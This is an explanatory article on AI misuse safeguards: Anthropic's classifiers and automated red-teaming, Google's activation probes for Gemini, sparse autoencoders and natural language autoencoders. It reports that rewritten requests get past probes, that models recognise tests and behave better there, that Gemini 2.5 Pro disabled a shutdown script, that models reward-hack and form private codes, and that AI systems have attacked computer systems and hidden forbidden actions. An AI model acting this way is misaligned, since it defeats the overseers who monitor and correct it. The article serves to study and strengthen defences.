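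The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The paper's summary reports a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. Compared with the old pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still enough to turn a large overhead into a small one.

The paper also compares the refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in Sharma and colleagues' paper, but the two systems enforced different rules. In the newer comparison, the old pair refused only 0.073 percent, and the final design refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Most of the reduction in refusals therefore seems to have come from something other than the new architecture.

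The evidence for robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. A single weakness in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 28 per million, above the old pair's 18.7. The bounty participants were also not the most capable attackers available. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

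### Automating the red-teaming

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, most of them with dates. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company called the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepted that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic kept classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

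One goal was to find weaknesses in those classifiers at least as well as all the bounty participants put together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, which set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence" of success. The company said it set the goal because it might one day have to stop opponents more sophisticated than its bounty programme could simulate, including large teams working for governments, and because it wanted a method it could keep improving.

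Anthropic completed the work on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of production classifiers, for 24 pairs in total. Anthropic reported that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the remaining one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

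Anthropic set this test, ran it and judged the result, and it has promised a fuller account. If the result holds up, engineers can learn within two days whether a new classifier has a weakness that people might take months to find. That speed is useful because the classifiers change often. One comparison covering less than five months included three generations. The result also means that the production classifiers had weaknesses the bounty missed. Outsiders with capable models could automate their own search for weaknesses, although Anthropic can limit how many attempts they make.

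### A model that waits for its filter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several safety measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage reproduced in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. The pause would last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Better red-teaming had just shown the company more of the classifiers' weaknesses and may have contributed to this finding, but Amodei's explanation did not mention it.

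The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next generation of models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this delay is meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

The inventors of a safety tool usually have to find a product team willing to install it. That team has a launch date to meet, and if the tool is late, the product is released without it. Microsoft, for example, released Windows XP and Windows Vista before it made Static Driver Verifier compulsory for its own drivers.

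Anthropic's models are now on hold until the classifiers are ready. Normally, a delay in finishing a safety tool hurts mainly the researchers who want people to use it, and the product team hardly notices. During the pause, every week of delay costs the company sales of a new model, so the people who build and sell models have a strong interest in getting the classifiers finished. Nolan reports that Anthropic has also reassigned dozens of technical employees from model development to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

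The release of Opus 4 in 2025 also depended on safeguards, but a written policy required them, whereas the new pause relies more on the company's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy left almost no meaningful commitments about releases, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it. A voluntary pause is some evidence against the fear that weaker rules would lead to careless releases, but Anthropic can also end it at its own discretion.

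The arrangement also puts pressure on the people who evaluate the classifiers, because finding them unready delays a product, whereas little is lost if an optional tool is found unready. Amodei gave no figure that would let outsiders tell when the classifiers have reached the standard. Each new model also needs its own probe, so evaluators will have to judge readiness again at the next release. The outside evaluators Anthropic has brought into the company may provide a check. CyberScoop reports that they come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and have "employee-like access" to the models.

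## Activation probes in Google's Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of how a lab prepared a probe for production. It describes work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes did fairly well on short requests but missed most attacks in very long ones. The researchers found designs that work on both, and their findings shaped the probes that Google has put into Gemini, its main family of language models. They did not find a good defence against people who adapt their requests to get past the probes.

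### From a diagnostic tool to a monitor

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. A network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer before. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition models and measured how accurately it identified what was in a picture. They compared these probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a measurement without affecting the model. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, the probes' error rate fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the deepest layer they tested, as each layer made the information a little easier for a simple classifier to use.

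Engineers can detect misuse with the same technique by changing the labels to harmful and harmless. Several teams tested such monitors in 2025. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with language models that read the text itself. The task was to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, using examples written by GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, most of which came from people. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models, using roughly a millionth of the computation. As few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used noticeably improved it.

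McKenzie and colleagues concluded that most of the detectors they tested, including the probes, were too inaccurate to be the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55 percent. One probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". They recommended probes as a first filter, as did Anthropic's study of filters that use less computation. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) treated a linear probe as the baseline in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* and looked for improvements that used more computation, such as first giving the model a description of what to look for.

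### Why probes missed attacks in long inputs

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because they look much like requests for help defending against them, and both look like ordinary programming. Detectors are needed because, as Google Cloud reports, state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran and China continue to misuse Gemini at every stage of their operations.

Kramár's team trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and programmers paste whole codebases into them. The team therefore built test prompts that combined a request with large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

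The simplest design is a linear probe that scores each token separately and takes the mean over all n tokens. With x for a token's activations and w for the learned weights:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Suppose ten tokens in a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score 0. The mean score is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens (50/100) and 0.0005 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens (50/100,000). A threshold of 0.1 would flag only the first prompt, although both contain the same request. In Google's tests, the mean probe missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones.

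An attention probe takes a weighted mean instead. It gives each token a score v and a positive weight a, both learned, so that relevant tokens count for more:

score = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

This reduces the dilution but does not remove it. The table continues the example, with each harmful token assumed to have 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Tokens in the prompt | Mean | Attention-weighted mean | Maximum |
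|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.96 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 900,000 | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 5 |

Google's ordinary attention probe missed 10 percent of the short attacks and 88 percent of the long ones.

### MultiMax and rolling windows

The maximum in the last column doesn't shrink as the prompt grows, and Kramár and colleagues based their MultiMax probe on this idea. The probe has several heads, each with its own learned weights for scoring tokens. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds these scores together. MultiMax missed 0.4 percent of the long attacks.

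The drawback is that a long harmless prompt gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 100 tokens would set off a false alarm 0.01 percent of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59 percent of the time. In the tests, MultiMax flagged 7.8 percent of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent.

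For further experiments, the team selected a compromise that computes an attention-weighted mean within a ten-token window, slides the window along the prompt and takes the highest result. If the ten harmful tokens in the example are consecutive, one window has a mean of 5, however long the prompt is. A stray harmless token that scores 5 among zeros raises its window's mean to only 0.5 if the weights are equal. The probe missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the long harmless prompts.

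Rolling windows do not always work best. McKenzie and colleagues had tried a simpler version and found that designs that used the whole conversation usually did better, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. When Kramár's team tested its own designs on public datasets where the data did not change between training and use, the ordinary attention probe was among the best. The new designs seem to help mainly with long inputs.

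The team also tried the more obvious solution of training an attention probe on long prompts, and that probe missed only 1.3 percent of the long attacks. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory and engineers had to build a system to move them in and out. With short prompts, the team could save the activations to disk once and train on small machines without running Gemini again.

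The researchers trained many probes, so it mattered that training each one took little compute. They started each design from 100 different random settings and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and arrived at the MultiMax idea by itself. Later programs were stranger and contained comments about "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy ideas. AlphaEvolve's final design did about as well as the rolling-window probe. It was also trained only on short prompts, although some long prompts counted toward the scores that guided the search.

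### Results on hard harmless cases and attacks

The team used nine test sets, none of which shared a prompt with the training data. Four sets contained only harmless prompts. Two of these held ordinary programming requests, short and long. The other two held hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. Some were short requests, for example to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened or to check the user's own code for weaknesses. Others were longer conversations about security that never turned malicious. The remaining five sets contained attacks, which included short requests, long prompts, conversations that became harmful over several turns, known jailbreaks, and requests that a language model had rewritten to get past detectors.

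The researchers combined the error rates into a weighted average to choose thresholds and rank the detectors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative. These weights reflect how rare real attacks are. The table gives the main results in percent. For the Gemini models in the table, the researchers used a fixed prompt to get a verdict on the text.

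| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.38 |
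| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 0.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.53 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Mean probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.18 |

The best probes performed nearly as well as Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and outperformed the smaller Flash Lite. No detector did best on every dataset. The rolling-window probe missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. But it missed only 2 percent of known jailbreaks, compared with 9 percent for Flash.

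Kramár and colleagues also write that one variant of their probe outperforms all the language models, but in their main results it has a weighted error of 2.50 percent and ranks behind Flash and Pro. The claim may be left over from an earlier version of the study, which gave missed attacks a fifth of their current weight. Under that weighting, the best probes do rank first. The researchers changed the weighting because the miss rates were extremely high. For example, the rolling-window probe had flagged only 0.2 percent of ordinary short requests but missed 39 percent of the attacks that developed over several turns. The ranking therefore depends on how much a lab minds missing an attack compared with blocking a customer, and a research team can't settle that alone.

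Some of the test sets were also small. All the published error rates for harmless conversations about security are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, in which one mistake changes the rate by 1.6 points. The best new designs clearly outperformed the mean probe, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. At a false-positive rate of 0.7 percent, the selected probe would still flag 7,000 of every million ordinary programming requests, which is a lot for a detector that blocks answers by itself.

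### Asking a language model only when the probe is unsure

Flash makes fewer mistakes on ordinary requests but costs too much to run on all of them. The team therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless;
- if the score is at or above the upper threshold, it treats the request as harmful;
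- if the score is in between, Flash decides.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to Flash and raises the cost. To set the thresholds, the researchers began with a policy that sent every request to Flash. They then let the probe take over requests with the highest or lowest scores, choosing whichever end added the least error per Flash call saved. Sometimes this reduced the error because the probe was right where Flash was wrong.

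The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending a random 8 percent of requests to Flash would give an expected error of 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04, or 2.59 percent, barely better than the probe's own 2.64 percent. The cascade got below Flash's 2.04 percent by sending Flash the requests with middling probe scores, where the probe tends to be wrong. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse. Using the larger Pro model instead raised the cost without reducing the error.

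These figures are less precise than they look. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, and the researchers used the test data to pick the best point on the curve, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. They also give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. If every request cost the same, neither share would reduce the cost to a fiftieth, so the requests sent to Flash were presumably shorter than average.

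Google's cascade has two thresholds, so its probe can also flag a request on its own, whereas the probe in Anthropic's system can only pass suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. Google's approach saves more computation, but no second classifier can correct the probe's most confident mistakes before they affect users.

### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Better probe designs did little against adversarial requests. On the requests that a language model had rewritten, the rolling-window probe missed 42 percent and the ordinary attention probe missed 43 percent. Flash missed 21 percent. A variant of the rolling-window probe missed 23 percent, but its results varied widely between training runs and it flagged nearly twice as many of the short hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks",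 and they cite researchers who argue that a significant reduction is extremely hard and perhaps impossible to achieve.

Programmers who paste in a codebase are not trying to fool anyone, so once the team understood how long inputs diluted the signal, a change to the formula mostly fixed the problem. For deliberate attacks, Kramár and colleagues suggest adding measures that apply to users as well as to single requests.

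### What Google has disclosed about deployment

According to Kramár and colleagues, their findings "directly informed" the successful deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. They call the deployment recent but give no date. The paper's seven authors thank 15 other people, from a group called Gemini Introspection, for adding probes to the production system. The research team worked with this group, so engineers on the product side were working on the probes before the paper appeared.

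The paper leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the deployment. Kramár and colleagues do not say which Gemini products use the probes, which design Google chose or whether it runs in a cascade. They also do not disclose the threshold in use, how many live requests the probes flag, or whether a flag blocks the answer, starts a review or affects the user's account. Anthropic, by comparison, published refusal rates from production traffic for its own probe. Google has a good reason for secrecy, since some of these details would help people avoid detection, but it leaves outsiders with only Google's judgement that the deployment was "successful".

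The study covered only the user's input. The researchers left for future work probes that read Gemini's answers or stop an answer partway. They had already worked out how an attention probe could run while the model writes an answer. For each head, the probe needs to store only its current weighted mean and the logarithm of the total weight so far. It updates both when a new token arrives, so the work per token does not grow with the length of the text.

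### Where probes are useful

OpenAI also uses probes, as the first layer of a monitoring system. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which shares a co-author with the Gemini study, recommends a language model for most classification tasks and a probe only in some situations. The clearest is the one Google faced, where a detector has to check an enormous number of requests at very low cost.

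Two studies of other uses for probes are similarly cautious. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes that predict when a model will state something false. In all but the smallest models, the model's own confidence in its answer was at least as good a signal. The study still found a "narrow but real" role for probes where a system must decide before the model has written anything. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) trained probes to recognise insecure code. On types of weakness absent from their training data, the probes scored a faulty function above its corrected version in 61 to 67 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. That can help rank code for review, but an operational detector needs a fixed threshold that works on one function at a time, which the researchers name as the main step left before deployment.

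Another obstacle is the lack of training examples when a new threat appears. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this with spam and dishonest answers. With ten or fewer examples of what they were meant to detect, probes did better on average if the training data also included thousands of ordinary cases rather than an equally small number. Adding variations written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons of a model as detectors, without any training examples. These generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search but usually not as well as trained classifiers.

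Probes read a model's activations, and they may become more important for monitoring the model itself. Many labs check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could miss more of what such a model is doing.

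### Probes from outside suppliers

A lab can now get some of its probes from outside suppliers. The best known is Goodfire, a start-up in which Anthropic has invested. Its platform lets customers examine and change models and includes monitors that work while a model is running. Goodfire and the Japanese internet company Rakuten developed probes that detect personal data in text. Goodfire tested ordinary activation probes as well as probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate components.

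Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to work it out. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three common tests of AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs. It reports that its probes detected cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed. An engineer could use the probes to pause a training run and repair a faulty task before the model learned to exploit it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, and the rates are high partly because its broad definition of reward hacking also counts reasoning about hidden tests.

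Other firms are entering the market. In *Glass-Box Security*, a conference talk for the security company Starseer, Hurd (2026) presented a similar approach to defending AI agents. The labs are interested too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

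An outside supplier of probes needs more access to a model than a supplier of text filters, which can run on a separate server. Goodfire had to modify the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, to collect its activations. Anyone can do this with an open model. With a closed model like Gemini, the lab would have to give the supplier access to its serving system or install the probe itself.

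## Sparse autoencoders and the interpretability teams' change of direction

An engineer who trains a probe has to decide in advance what it should detect. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, wanted a method that could find a model's concepts without specifying them first, and from 2023 many of them worked on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that SAEs had performed worse than ordinary probes on a safety task, and announced that the team would give the technique lower priority. Anthropic's team, whose early results had started much of the interest in SAEs, has since also moved towards work with more immediate uses, and some of its newer methods now support monitors in production.

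### How a sparse autoencoder works

Looking for concepts in a network by examining one neuron at a time rarely works, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that the network loses little by this, since only a few concepts matter for any one piece of text and they seldom interfere with each other.

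An SAE is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns a set of activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each d is a direction that the SAE learns during training, each f says how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. In one SAE for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, x had 3,584 numbers and f about 131,000. Training minimises

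loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Suppose the SAE can rebuild some activations with 50 components and an error of 4, or with 100 components and an error of 3. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 4.5 and 4, so training favours the more accurate version. If λ is 0.05, the losses are 6.5 and 8, so training favours the sparser one.

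Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Researchers hope that components which are seldom active will match concepts, so they, or a language model, label each component by looking at the texts that activate it. They grade a label by how well another model can use it to predict the component's response to new text. Average grades can mislead, though. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE would get excellent grades because most of its components each recognise one particular pair of words, even though a few unintelligible components do all the reconstruction.

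### What researchers hoped for in 2023 and 2024

If SAEs had worked as hoped, a researcher could have taken any activations and read off the concepts in them. That would have made many other tasks easier, such as monitoring the component for deception or switching off the one for a dangerous subject. Google DeepMind's team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. The more ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer whole networks, and SAEs were supposed to identify the components. *Reverse engineering*, a page in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working towards that aim.

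The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and considered an SAE better if it had a smaller reconstruction error for the same number of active components. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team later called this a tactical mistake. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error would make possible. The remaining error also contained more than noise, because larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in it.

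### The test on harmful intent

The team then chose a task that people outside interpretability cared about, recognising when a user's prompt asks for something harmful. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public set of such requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests, which still counted as harmful whether or not the model would have refused them. They made others harmless by changing the question, for instance to ask only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the final test set had 3,850, with different source datasets, jailbreaks and harmless rewordings.

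The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the final test. A probe on raw activations can pick up any pattern, even an accidental one, in thousands of numbers. They thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful components would have to rely on relevant patterns.

The opposite happened. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the final test. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best single SAE component could not properly separate even the training examples. A probe on about 20 components could, and it did well on familiar held-out examples, but it was distinctly worse on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

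In a second experiment, the researchers passed the activations through an SAE and trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations. The table shows how much lower this probe scored than one trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training examples | Familiar kind, held out | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

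The loss on the final test was 16 to 27 times as large as on familiar held-out examples. The SAE had apparently lost information that a detector needs for unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar ones would not have shown this.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs did badly. The model may not build "harmful intent" out of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Alternatively, the model may build it that way but the SAEs missed some of the concepts, which better training might fix.

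SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Among the SAE components that best separated the two datasets, one responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The team corrected the data, which also improved the training of the ordinary probe that went on to win, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The probe's near-perfect score is also not a reliable guide to its performance in production, given how many rewritten requests got past Google's later probes.

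### Why the team lowered its priority

The DeepMind researchers wrote that their own result would not have been enough to make them change direction, but other groups were finding much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes had no consistent advantage over strong baselines, and that simpler methods could find faults in datasets about as well. Their result is more convincing because they had wanted SAEs to do better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled that they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, and that each advantage disappeared once they had looked hard for a good alternative.

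Apollo Research had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, and other studies had poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. Fewer results favoured SAEs. An Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for them. They also did better at detecting personal data, the task that Goodfire and Rakuten worked on, except when all the text was in English. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists further flaws in the technique.

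Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They kept the technique for exploring puzzling behaviour and said they might return to it if someone solved its main problems.

### A test of usefulness

By the end of 2025 the team had applied the same reasoning to its whole programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December, it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had been moving toward this position for some time. A summary of his July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would still help, if other methods filled the gaps.

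The team gave several reasons. Models had begun to do things worth explaining, such as resisting shutdown. Complete reverse-engineering still seemed a long way off after years of work. Most interpretability methods explain a single step of computation, but a recent model may write thousands of words of reasoning and use several tools before it acts.

Under the new approach, a project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a "proxy task", which researchers can measure today. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to discover it. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a confirming prediction or effect that people can check without using interpretability's own concepts.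 The team acknowledged that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a poor benchmark.

The team also wanted researchers to try the simplest method first. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations. Simplicity matters even more in production. "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it," the team wrote. Every extra part brings settings to choose and bugs to fix.

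In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. They performed worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This seriously limits their use in operation, since a lab that builds a misuse detector has already decided what it wants to detect.

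### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before its release in 2025, the rate had fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so this was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour:

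v = activations for "you are in a test" − activations for "you are talking to a real user"

adjusted activations = activations − c × v

The constant c sets the strength of the adjustment. DeepMind reports that with the adjustment, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases.

The 8 percent figure needs care because v might also contain something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could then cause the behaviour that the test was supposed to reveal. The DeepMind researchers doubted that this had happened, but called it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's team also found other vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more, so the result depends on which vector researchers choose.

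The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. Nanda called the methods "incredibly stupid" and the work "really impactful".

An immature tool's errors are easier to tolerate in an audit before release, because a few specialists apply the tool to one model and can debate or discard a result before it affects any customer. Anthropic's interpretability researchers later helped audit Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

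### Turning activations into text

A steering vector still requires someone to guess the relevant concept. In a companion piece to the December statement, Google DeepMind's team suggested that training language models to describe activations in words might avoid this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's version in May. Subhash Kantamneni had led one of the negative studies of SAEs the year before.

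A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. Researchers record the activations h at one point in a text.
2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a description of it.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces its best guess, ĥ.
4. The verbalizer gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², so a closer guess earns more.

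The description replaces the SAE's long list of numbers. An SAE's components need labels afterwards, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, while a description is already in English. The two models first train on summaries of the text before h, because training is unstable otherwise. The version in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes eight descriptions for each set of activations and learns from those that earn the most reward.

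Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6. Its descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

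The main weakness is that the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can use a description, not on whether the description is true. If the verbalizer described all activations about tax law as "a sailor writes home", and the reconstructor learned what this phrase stood for, the reward could be nearly perfect but a human reader would be badly misled.

This can happen, at least in artificial conditions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of models consistently developed private codes of this kind in a test where the researchers knew the true content. The share of statements that the reconstruction relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. Two obvious changes to the training did not solve the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier study by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out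 the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying those activations.

However, the descriptions are not all code. In Anthropic's evaluations, they became more informative during training and could, for example, reveal a user's occupation when the context implied it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* and found that an autoencoder also works on lightly retrained versions of the model it was made for. Accuracy fell noticeably only for the largest of the four. Reusing the autoencoder would save work at a lab that updates its models often, although an entirely new model would presumably need a new one.

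### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey said that over the previous year Anthropic's interpretability team had turned to work it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main goal had long been to break networks into understandable components and explain how these work together. Explaining networks completely had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better.

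One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another was the need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators may need to know whether the model thought its target was real, and the transcript does not always show this. The team has put considerable work into these investigations, including Anthropic's reports on its cybersecurity incidents and on one during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

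Anthropic also bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. These tools are separate from the probes in its misuse classifiers, which also use activations but only produce a score. Lindsey's team does not consider the text tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The research on private codes helps to explain this caution. A false description can be as fluent as a true one. An investigator who reads that a model "suspects a test" can vary the prompt, try another tool and drop the idea if nothing supports it. A monitor that relies on such descriptions handles far too many cases to check each one this way. If a wrong description made it miss a danger and there were no other safeguard, nobody would notice. It can still be valuable as an extra layer, because its mistakes probably differ from those of a monitor that reads only what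 the model writes.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

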